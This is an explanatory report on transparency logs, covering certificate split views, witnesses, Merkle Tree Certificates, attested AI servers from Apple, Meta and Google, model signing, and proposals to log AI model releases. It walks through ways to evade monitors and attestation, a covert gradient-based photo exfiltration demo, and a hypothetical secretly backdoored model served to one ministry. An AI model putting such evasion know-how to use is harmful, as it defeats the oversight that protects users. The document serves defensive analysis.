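An attack on ten people, with one connection each, has about a 0.1% chance of being detected. The chance reaches 50% at roughly 7,000 connections, and an attack on the scale of the Iranian one in 2011 would almost certainly be caught. These figures assume that every victim uses Chrome with auditing on and that the attacker does not block the reports. Repeated visits by the same person may add less than the formula suggests, because Chrome keeps a record of recent checks to avoid duplicates. Under the standard setting, a browser can upload at most three full reports in its lifetime.

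DeBlasio drew the same conclusion, writing that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for finding logs' unintended failures. The auditor had recently detected such a failure in the Sabre 2025h1 log, which had signed SCTs but had not added the certificates in time.

To change this, Chrome would have to check connections hundreds or thousands of times as often, which would reveal far more about its users. Lehmkuhl hoped to avoid this with private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database record without revealing which one. His first idea was to check the least popular 5% of page loads four times as often, which would raise costs by about 15%. He also suggested checking popular sites so often that attacking even one person would be risky. Chrome's engineers were interested, but DeBlasio doubted that better privacy would make auditing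 much more valuable unless auditing could also detect a single bad SCT with high probability.

### Witnesses

Witnesses make it hard to get a second history accepted, whereas gossip and auditing are ways to look for one after the victim has accepted it.

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's tree heads. It has to remember only the latest tree head it saw from each log. When the log has grown, its operator sends the witness the new tree head and a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its cosignature. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, the witness thereby attests that, as of a given time, the largest consistent tree it had seen from the log had this root hash. The timestamp lets a monitor notice if an operator is hiding recent entries by showing it an old tree head.

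The user's software then checks the log's signature, the cosignatures and the inclusion proof. All of these can arrive with the entry, so the software does not have to ask anyone else about it, which would reveal the site the user is visiting. The overhead is small. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds a log and witnesses to a service that looks up people's encryption keys by email address. This took fewer than 500 lines of code, and waiting for the witnesses delays each update by less than a second.

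Witnesses countersign a tree without reading its entries, so they would sign one that contained a forged certificate for a bank. Somebody at the bank would still have to find the certificate.

#### How many witnesses have to lie

Suppose there are n witnesses and software accepts a tree head with cosignatures from any k of them. For a split view, the operator needs k cosignatures on the victim's tree head and k on the one for the monitors, or 2k in all. Only n witnesses exist, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. An honest witness signs only one history, which means that a split view needs at least

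2k − n

dishonest witnesses. If the result is zero or less, the operator does not need any.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed | Witnesses that can be offline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |

A stricter rule makes deception harder but outages more likely, since the log cannot publish a usable tree head without k cosignatures. To keep the reliability of the 3-of-10 rule, a log operator can require more cosignatures for monitors than for users. In Valsorda's example, monitors get cosignatures from at least 8 of the 10 witnesses. Since 3 + 8 = 11, the victim's group and the monitors' group must share at least one witness, and a split view is possible only if that witness is dishonest.

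The formula treats witnesses as independent of one another and of the log, but one of the witnesses for Valsorda's keyserver is not independent of the log. The keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own company, Geomys, which also runs the keyserver. Geomys could therefore carry out a split view without anyone else's help by getting one history cosigned by Google and the other by Mullvad, then adding its own cosignature to both. If the keyserver required cosignatures from both Google and Mullvad and did not count Geomys's, Geomys would need the help of both.

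### The witness networks of 2025 and 2026

Few witnesses are ready for serious use, and those that are tend not to be independent of one another. TrustFabric, the team that develops Google's log software, began with OmniWitness, a program that volunteers ran. It followed several logs, including one that records versions of software written in the programming language Go. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that it was hard to keep everyone's software and list of logs up to date. The team then built ArmoredWitness, a small device with open hardware and software that a custodian only has to plug in. Fifteen were in use when the article appeared. The custodians were spread around, but TrustFabric operated all the devices, and the article counts it as the only organisation whose reputation stood behind them, so in the formula above they are closer to one witness than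 to fifteen.

Sigsum, a project for logging signatures on software releases and other files, published its first set of rules for production use with version 0.13.0 of its tools. The rules rely on two logs and three witnesses, run by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that all three companies have the same parent company. The project expects to add more independent witnesses in later versions.

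A shared list called the Witness Network has made it easier for logs and witnesses to find each other. The operator of a new log applies once, and the participating witnesses add the log automatically. Most of these witnesses are still for testing, however:

- Google had development and staging witnesses in April 2026 and was still preparing one for production, according to transparency.dev.
- IPng Networks had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs by November 2026, but had no launch date for a production witness.
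- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes an experimental witness on the same machine as the company's production certificate logs. If it fails at night, no alarm wakes the staff.

All three organisations also run certificate logs. They have the skills and the machines for the job, but a log watched mainly by other log operators depends on a small group of people who know each other well.

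### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browsers do not require cosignatures for today's certificates, but they are likely to require them for the next kind, Merkle Tree Certificates. Browser makers want these mainly because signatures that should resist quantum computers are large. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out private keys from the public keys now in use. A signature produced by ML-DSA-65, a US standard designed to resist such an attack, takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today. A connection typically involves two signatures from CAs and two SCTs. Chopra and Rathi (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core*, calculate that these four would grow from 256 bytes to 13,236.

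Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the CA keeps its own log, avoid most of this because one signature can cover many certificates. The CA periodically signs a tree head, and independent cosigners check that the new tree extends the old one and countersign the head. Each certificate then has an inclusion proof in place of the CA's signature.

The certificate comes in two forms. A standalone certificate includes the cosigners' signatures, so any browser that trusts them can check it. A landmark certificate has no signatures from the CA or cosigners, so the browser must already have the hash of the relevant part of the tree, for example from an update. Chopra and Rathi estimate that the proof in a landmark certificate takes about 736 bytes, which is 23 hashes and enough for roughly eight million certificates. The website still has to send its own public key and sign the connection, so some of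 the extra size remains. Standalone certificates save much less, because three ML-DSA-65 cosignatures would take almost 10,000 bytes.

#### What changes for a dishonest operator

Omission no longer works, because the browser rejects a certificate without a valid inclusion proof. As ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, writes, a certificate "cannot exist outside the Merkle tree". However, a dishonest CA could build a second tree and put the forged certificate there. Only the cosigners prevent this, so protection against split views again depends on how many cosigners there are, how many the browser requires and whether they are independent.

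Landmark certificates also make split views harder. If a browser maker sends the same hashes to all its users, a CA needs the browser maker's help to prepare a special tree for one victim.

Some cosigners also act as mirrors, which keep a full copy of the log. An ordinary witness needs only hashes to check a consistency proof, so it could countersign a tree whose entries the CA then refuses to publish. A mirror can publish those entries itself.

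In *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), Google suggests that organisations hoping to become CAs could first prove themselves as mirrors. This would bring in capable cosigners, but many would be current or future competitors of the CAs they watch. Competitors have a reason to report each other's mistakes, though as a group they also have some interest in lenient rules.

#### How far the plans have come

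Chrome has no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with the larger signatures. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that organisations could apply from July 2026 to have test cosigners included in Chrome. Google plans to open a separate root program for other CAs in the third quarter of 2027, after established log operators have helped to start public use.

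Apple committed to the same design in September 2026. Its rules require three cosignatures and limit certificates to seven days of validity, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic (2026)). Let's Encrypt aims to launch a test service in late 2026 and a production service in 2027. In November it announced a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to develop the new CA (Let's Encrypt (2026)).

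Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) describes the CA it is building for this purpose. Cloudflare has applied to four root programs, according to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). In early December it moved the deadline for its whole post-quantum migration from 2029 to the end of 2027, and it wants to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that about 73% of people's connections to Cloudflare already use post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys, but the websites still prove their identity with the old kind of certificate.

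Google is also moving quickly, and Chrome plans to stop trusting CA keys on the elliptic curve P-256, a smaller curve in the same family as eMudhra's, on 15 March 2027 (Stephanie (2026), in *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul*). With dates this close, CAs and browser makers may have to choose the first cosigners from whichever organisations are ready, even if others are more independent.

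### Who can be blamed

Finding a forged certificate is of limited use if nobody can tell who was responsible. Treitz and Künnemann studied whether the evidence would identify everyone who caused a forgery to be accepted, without accusing anyone innocent. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist in a given model. Their model lets the attacker control the network and corrupt CAs, logs and monitors, but not break the cryptography.

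| Design | Who must be honest for a guilty CA to be identified | Can a lying log be identified? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate Transparency alone | The monitor and the logs | No |
| With SCT auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| With gossip | The monitor and the logs | Yes |

In each case, the monitor must also know which certificates are genuine, and the auditing results apply only to certificates that someone audits.

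The difference between auditing and gossip comes from what the browser hands over. In auditing, it hands over a certificate with its SCTs. The CA's signature on the certificate incriminates the CA, and the SCTs incriminate the logs. In gossip, the browser hands over a tree head, which shows only what the log's operator signed. If gossip reveals that a log has hidden an entry, the monitor knows that the operator cheated, but without the certificate it cannot tell whether the entry was forged or harmless. A malicious operator could even hide a legitimate certificate to cast suspicion on an innocent CA.

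The monitor itself might ignore a reported forgery. Treitz and Künnemann show that signed receipts could expose this. The monitor would give each browser a receipt for what it had seen, and a domain owner who later found the forgery could use the receipt as evidence. They offer this as an illustration and have not designed a practical system.

Users still depend on the logs for certificates that nobody audits. An attacker can choose any two of the seven or eight accepted operators, so all but one of them must be unwilling to work with the attacker. Treitz and Künnemann describe Chrome's auditing as opt-in, but it has also covered the standard setting since at least 2023. Their stronger guarantee therefore applies more widely than they suggest, although auditing is still rare, at one connection in 10,000.

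The proofs do not cover witnesses or Merkle Tree Certificates, but the reasoning about evidence suggests one advantage of these certificates. Because the CA runs the log, two contradictory tree heads would directly incriminate the CA or whoever had its key, and investigators would not have to work out whether the log had acted alone.

### Has a log ever shown a split view on purpose?

No deliberate split view by a certificate log appears to be publicly known. Monitors have found contradictory tree heads, such as Izenpe's, but these were attributed to mistakes.

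The lack of a known case is fairly good evidence that nobody has used hidden certificates on a large scale in recent years, because Chrome would probably have checked some of the connections and found the forged certificates missing from the logs. But it is very weak evidence against attacks on a few people. If an attack on ten people has a 0.1% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of a hundred such attacks is only about 10%.

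A better reason to think split views are rare is that attackers have had easier options. A forger who wants to hide a certificate from everyone but the victim has to find two log operators willing to risk permanently losing browsers' trust. The interception at Jabber.ru went unnoticed for months even though its certificates were public. Anyone who attacks software that does not check SCTs can ignore the logs. Split views would become more attractive to attackers if website owners watched the logs more closely and more software required proof of logging.

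## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: logging the software that runs AI models

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a system of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or computer, such as summarising an email. Apple said it would publicly log the software on these servers, and that its devices would not send data to a server running unlogged software. Among AI services, this is the closest parallel to a browser rejecting an unlogged certificate.

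A server has to read a request to answer it, which rules out the end-to-end encryption that protects messages between two people. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they do not yet scale to large language models, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company. Users of most AI services therefore depend on the operator's promise not to keep or misuse what they send. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, says that outsiders generally cannot check such a promise.

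### From the phone to a logged server

The procedure has six steps:

1. Apple finishes a release of the server software and adds its measurements, which are hashes of the code, to an append-only log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and runs only code that Apple has signed.
3. The phone asks for available servers. Another company relays its messages and hides its network address from Apple.
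4. Each server on offer supplies an attestation, a signed statement from its hardware about exactly which software it is running. The attestation is tied to a public key that only this server can use.
5. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the log. If either check fails, it does not use that server.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it, and attaches a token showing that it may use the service without identifying its owner. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.

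A browser and an iPhone both treat a missing log entry as a reason to stop, but different parties stand behind the check:

| | Website certificates | Private Cloud Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the log records | Certificates signed by many CAs | Software releases signed by Apple |
| Who makes the software that checks | Browser makers | Apple |
| Who runs the logs | Several organisations, at least two of which must sign | Apple |
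| Who can recognise a bad entry | Usually only the domain's owner | Anyone able to analyse the software |

Apple's system does better on the last row, because code that copies users' requests would look suspicious to anyone who found it. But each entry covers an entire operating system and its applications, which take far longer to examine than a certificate. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, stresses that publishing a program does not automatically make it trustworthy; somebody has to review it.

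### What attestation rests on

The log is useful only if servers cannot misreport their software. Processors built for attestation contain a private key that they are designed never to release. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software before running it, and later signs a report containing those hashes. The manufacturer certifies the processor's key, much as a CA certifies a website's.

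Anyone who extracted such a key could run their own software on an ordinary computer and sign a report naming a genuine, logged release. The phone would find that release in the log and send its data. The log would look normal, as DigiCert's CT2 log did after the break-in there.

The keys must also be sound. Mortensen gave the example of a manufacturer giving every machine the same trivial private key, which would undermine the whole arrangement. He was describing a hypothetical, not accusing Apple, but eMudhra's private key of 4 shows that such mistakes happen.

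Apple tries to make physical attacks expensive and easy to notice. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server and arming a tamper switch. At the data centre, Apple inspects the server again while an observer from outside the company watches. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines Apple's controls over how it prepared these servers during the year to April 2026.

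Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from one compromised server. The relay and the anonymous tokens hide the user's identity from the system that assigns servers, so an attacker cannot easily steer a particular person's data to the compromised machine. Each phone also encrypts its request to only a few servers, so one compromised server can read only a small share of the traffic.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel and NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must rest on at least two independent manufacturers. Stealing one manufacturer's key should therefore not be enough to forge an attestation, although users now depend on more companies'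 hardware and firmware. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections on the new servers over a summer preview period.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the operating system, applications and other executable files of every release, so that researchers can compare them with the logged measurements. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools for checking the log's consistency and for running a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, with demonstration models included. Apple has also released the source code of some important components, and offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server and $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

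Researchers cannot compile that source code and check that the result matches the published program, because Apple's builds are not reproducible. They have to work from the compiled program, which is large and much harder to read. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the contents list of Apple's security guide in 2026. The guide now has chapters on image generation, speech, the analysis of home security video, and settings that Apple can change while a server is running.

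*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), by the first outside team to reverse-engineer the phone's side of the system, confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the documented protocol. But the team found that the servers checked access tokens less strictly than Apple had described. The system uses a long-lived token to obtain a batch of "one-time" tokens, each meant for a single request. The researchers could use the same one-time token two to five times. The server also accepted a long-lived token after they overwrote its signature with zeros. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature, but the check appeared to be switched off.

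None of this exposed anyone's requests, and an attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token. But it shows that the live service can behave differently from the published source code. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

#### A logged program that keeps the photographs

A match between server and log shows which program is running, but not whether that program protects users' data. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a small model of the system. They wrote two programs that process photographs and put both in the model's log. One deleted each photograph afterwards, and the other secretly kept data from it. Both passed the client's checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs.

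The second program did not store the picture itself. It performed one step of training on a small neural network and kept part of the gradient, the list of numbers that says how to adjust the network. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results and adds a further number b. If ℓ is the network's error, the rules of calculus give

∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂b) × xⱼ.

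Dividing the gradient for each weight by the gradient for b therefore recovers the pixel. If the stored values are 0.04 and 0.05, the pixel was 0.8. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, which take up 48 kilobytes, and Husain and Nguyen reconstructed each one almost exactly. The method works this well only for a single image and a suitable kind of network, and it recovers the shrunken image the network received, not the full-size photograph.

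The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is no evidence that Apple keeps photographs. It also did not include reviewers, and anyone who analysed the second program could have found the code that saved the gradient, even though the client could not. Apple's real servers have further protections, such as a disk whose encryption keys change at every restart and a short list of permitted operational records. But Apple could weaken those protections in a later release, and the phone would accept that release too once it was in the log. Reviewers would find it harder to detect behaviour hidden in a model's weights, which contain no readable instructions.

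### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, but had another company run the log. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, Cloudflare records a hash of each component and signs it. The app has Cloudflare's public key built in and rejects any server that cannot present the right signatures. Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's help, or its signing key, to make an unmodified app accept a server running an unlogged program.

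Cloudflare's signature works like an SCT, but its log has no Merkle tree. A footnote in the white paper calls it "a simple log maintained by a third party". Outsiders can download the entries, but they get no consistency proof that Cloudflare hasn't changed old ones, so they must either keep their own copies to compare or trust Cloudflare.

Meta also lets outsiders inspect less of its system than Apple does. It promises the programs only to "eligible researchers" and keeps the AI models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private. The log contains hashes of these too, so an outsider can see that Meta has changed a prompt but can't read the new one. A new prompt could, for instance, make the model leave certain subjects out of its summaries.

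#### Attacks that would have left the log unchanged

Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several that would have defeated the log without altering it:

- The server read a settings file after the hardware had measured the software. An insider at Meta could have used the file to load a malicious program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have been valid.
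- The measurement also left out tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. False tables could have introduced an imaginary device with access to protected memory.
- Attestations were not tied to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and keys, and used them indefinitely to pose as a genuine server.

Meta fixed all three. To fix the last, it made each attestation include a random value from the user's device, so an old attestation no longer works. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. It also began logging the identities of its authorised servers, which should stop an attacker from using a key taken from a processor bought elsewhere.

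AMD's hardware protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks, and data passes unencrypted between Meta's NVIDIA processors when a model needs several of them. Meta argues that these links are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping them. NCC Group (2025), another security company that reviewed the service, found no way in the source code to get around its limits on data use. But it warned that AMD's and NVIDIA's technologies have "imperfect track records", and that outsiders could fully verify the system only if every file were open-source and covered by attestation.

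### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run Gemini models on its own processors. At launch, the system relied more on a hired auditor than on public inspection. Google wrote in its technical brief that an outside auditor had validated the design, and left further transparency and attestation to a later roadmap. eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* reports that observers welcomed Google's willingness to publish hashes but noted that the company controls the infrastructure.

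NCC Group audited the system between April and September 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the auditor found three problems with attestation, and a weakness in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the relay problem as low risk because traffic from many simultaneous users would make it hard to match a request to a person. NCC Group (2025) acknowledged limits to its coverage of several components, including the relay and Google's log, T-Log.

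### What Apple could still hide

Suppose that Apple wanted to read some users' requests, or that a government ordered it to. Apple could not do this with an altered program missing from the log, because ordinary iPhones would not use it. Logging the program would leave permanent evidence, but outsiders might not be able to interpret it in time. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry, or less if the related updates come out sooner. A program logged on 1 March could therefore run until 30 May while outsiders had only its hash.

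Apple could also use an update to remove the log check from a phone, because it writes the software that performs the check. Dittmar and colleagues have shown that outsiders can examine this software. An update sent to everyone would probably be noticed, but one sent to a single person's phone might not be.

Since Apple runs the log, it could also create a split view by showing a victim's phone a different version of the log from the one others see. Independent witnesses would make this much harder, but Apple's announcements mention none. WhatsApp's arrangement is stronger on this point because Cloudflare signs the entries, though Meta still writes the app that checks the signatures.

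Apple argues that it has made secret changes risky. Researchers can download every release, the rewards give them a reason to inspect it, and the anonymous routing is meant to force an attacker to compromise the system widely, which someone would be likely to detect. Meta similarly argues that any attempt to weaken its guarantees must either stop the service from receiving data or become publicly discoverable. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple go further by forbidding the photograph software to keep anything derived from an image, blocking its storage and outgoing connections by default, and letting independent reviewers verify both.

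If a reviewer found a malicious release, the log would link it to Apple. Browser makers removed Symantec from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, but no root program could remove Apple from the iPhone. Any penalty would have to come from customers, courts or regulators.

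## Proposals to log AI model releases

Apple and Meta log the software behind a few AI features, but most AI services have no such log. Their customers cannot tell whether they are using the model the developer announced, or the same model as other customers.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, on a model hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where anyone can download them. Users do not know whether somebody has altered the files. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Their customers see only the model's answers, which often vary between requests even when the model stays the same, so they might not notice if the developer replaced the model and kept its name.

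Attackers have already used model hubs. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found more than a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face, and others who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. A stranger with such a token might be able to upload files under its owner's name, and some owners can change hundreds of models. Other uploaders imitate the names of well-known organisations.

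Meiklejohn and colleagues take the attack on DigiNotar as one of their starting points. They think it may be impossible to prevent such attacks, which rely on old problems like malware and stolen passwords. They therefore want publishers to sign their models and log each signature, so that misuse can be detected, as it can with Certificate Transparency.

### How a publisher signs a model

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the procedure:

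1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the settings.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and puts the signature in a separate file next to the model.
4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

One signature covers the whole manifest, so a mix of genuine files from two releases fails verification. In an example, Red Hat signs one of IBM's small Granite models and then deletes a settings file. Verification fails even though the weights are unchanged.

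Weights can take up terabytes, so the software splits large files into pieces C₁ to Cₙ, hashes these separately, and computes

H(H(C₁) || … || H(Cₙ)).

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the hashing and signing of models on a machine with 128 virtual processors. A 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at almost 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Signing and logging accounted for about half a second in each case. A user who wants to verify a model has to hash it again.

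Having to manage keys has put many publishers off signing their models. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign uploads with their own keys, but fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. Sigstore, a project that grew out of a 2020 attack on SolarWinds software, removes the need for long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the account to a newly made key and expires after about ten minutes. The publisher signs the manifest, deletes the key, and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, which is distributed with the model so that users can check it offline.

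The log lets publishers look for signatures they did not make. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that it assures users they have the same version as everyone else, but a publisher could sign two different models under the same name and version and log both. Both models would pass a user's check, so somebody would have to notice the duplicate.

#### A certificate that never expired

In November 2026 the security company Chainguard found a way around Sigstore's ten-minute limit. Users may check a signature years after the certificate expires, so their software needs evidence, from the log or a separate timestamp, that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

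The flaw involved Ed25519, a signature scheme that uses an elliptic curve, as eMudhra's keys did. A signature consists of a point R and a number s, and is valid if

s × G = R + h × A,

where A is the public key and h is a hash that depends on the message. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. If A is zero, h × A is also zero whatever the message, and only s × G = R remains. A single signature that satisfies this equation is valid for every possible file.

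An attacker with one stolen login token could therefore have obtained a certificate for the zero key and a timestamp for that signature, then attached both to new files indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the problem. A simple test would have caught the bad key, as with eMudhra's private key of 4.

### Who signs models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its software for signing AI models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A specification for the signature format followed in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a certificate or a bare key, but only Sigstore signatures go into the public log.

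Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that users check the models against the company's public certificate, and does not mention a log entry. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face and tells users to check them using Sigstore and a named IBM email address.

Kaggle, which belongs to Google, tried signing models automatically as publishers uploaded them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype.

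| Where | Who signs | Public log entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's NGC Catalog | NVIDIA, with its own key | None mentioned |
| IBM's Granite 4.0 on Hugging Face | IBM, through Sigstore | Yes |
| Kaggle's prototype | The hub, in the uploader's name | Yes |
| Hugging Face's older system | The uploader, with their own key | No |

Automatic signing could raise the share of signed models well above 2%, because uploaders would not have to do anything. But the hub would also sign whatever a thief uploaded with a stolen token. The real owner could discover the upload by checking the log.

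Users mostly have to decide for themselves whether to check a model's signature. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models automatically checks downloaded files against checksums, but verifying the signature is a separate step for the user. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but model hubs and the software that loads models have no similar rule.

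### Claims about training data

A signature shows who published a model but not how they made it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers also publish a commitment to their training data. This commitment is a single hash of the list of training items. A developer could later use it to prove that a particular item, such as a copyrighted article, was or was not on the list, without revealing the rest.

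The developer puts each item D into a Merkle tree at the position

H(F(k, D)),

where k is a secret key and F is a verifiable random function. Its results look random, but the developer can prove that each one is correct without revealing k. The entry at that position is H(D, r), where r is a random number. To answer a question about an article, the developer computes its position, proves that the position is right, and shows either the entry or that nothing is there. The random positions keep a proof about one item from revealing its neighbours, and r keeps outsiders from testing guesses against the hashes.

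The researchers built such a tree for 100 million items in 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. But the method finds only exact matches, so if the developer trained on a copy of the article with one comma changed, it could truthfully prove that the original was not on the list.

The developer could also commit to a list that differs from the data it used for training. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work, because ruling it out requires evidence from the training run.

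### A registry for governments

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries mainly for governments to read, unlike a public log, which is open to anyone. Developers would have to register their most capable models before deployment and confirm or update the entries twice a year. An entry would describe the model's size, training data, the computing power used, security measures and safety test results. The registry would be "pragmatically confidential", since some of this information is commercially valuable or could help others build dangerous models.

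The enforcement is more like the way browsers enforce Certificate Transparency than anything in model signing. Businesses that use a powerful model would have to check that its developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would lose customers. Governments could also fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover.

McKernon and colleagues argue against making registration a licence. They think safety tests are still too immature to support mandatory standards, and that a registry should first give governments the knowledge to write good rules. An entry would therefore not mean that anyone had approved the model.

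Some governments already had narrower registries when the proposal appeared. New York City listed algorithmic tools used by its own agencies, and China required developers of certain algorithms to register within ten days of publication. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The proposed national registry would be a poor way to find a secretly altered model. Developers could register related models as a family and maintain details for only the most capable ones. The proposal's summary of what an entry should contain does not include a hash of the weights. An official could learn from the registry that a model exists and who is responsible for it, but could not use the entry to identify the exact version running on a server.

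### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Before releasing a model, a developer may publish a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, and a system card with test results. Outsiders cannot confirm that the developer tested the same model it sells, or that it published every answer. A proposal from 2026 would address this in three ways:

- Each version's name would include its hash, so that customers could tell today's "Model 4.5" from tomorrow's.
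- The developer would run the safety tests on hardware that provides attestation and records every input and output.
- It would deposit an exact copy of the model with a third party, for release on conditions set in advance, such as when public models are already more capable in every area of risk that the tests cover.

Once the copy was public, anyone could check its hash and repeat the tests.

Repeating a test exactly is hard. A model's words are usually chosen partly at random, and even without that randomness, computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In common double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A busy server may do the additions for the same request in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can change a word and then the rest of the answer. The proposal therefore requires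 software that fixes the order, because otherwise a mismatch would not be evidence that the developer had cheated.

A developer could also run the tests ten times and publish a complete record of only the best run. To prevent this, it would have to log each run before starting it, so that missing results would be obvious.

### An altered model for one government customer

Suppose a ministry uses an AI model over the internet to look for security flaws in its software. An engineer at the model's developer secretly retrains a copy to overlook one kind of flaw and sends only the ministry's requests to that copy. Public tests find nothing wrong because everyone else still gets the original. The ministry, like the Gmail users in Iran in 2011, is the only one to see the substitute.

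A similar fear about the developer itself came up in court in 2026. The US Defense Department argued that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified networks (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). The company also said the Pentagon could test models before deployment (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). A log could help with part of such a dispute by showing that the model in use is the one the department tested, though it could not show how that model would behave in a war.

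#### If the engineer does not log the copy

A ministry's own software has to reject answers from any server that cannot provide a logged hash of its model. Otherwise, an engineer can alter the model and leave the altered version out of the log.

The server must also be unable to give a false hash, which requires attestation like Apple's. The attestation has to cover the weights, because the program that runs them may be identical for both models. It also has to cover the standing instructions and any settings that affect the answers. Otherwise the engineer could change those instead of the weights, much as an insider at Meta could have used WhatsApp's unmeasured settings file.

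Tools for tying weights to hardware are at an early stage. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open format for restricting a model to approved machines, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

#### If the engineer logs the copy

The ministry's software will now accept the altered model, and somebody has to spot its entry among the routine ones. A developer that updated each of ten models every two weeks would log 260 versions a year. If it also updated a customised model for each of 500 clients every month, it would log another 6,000.

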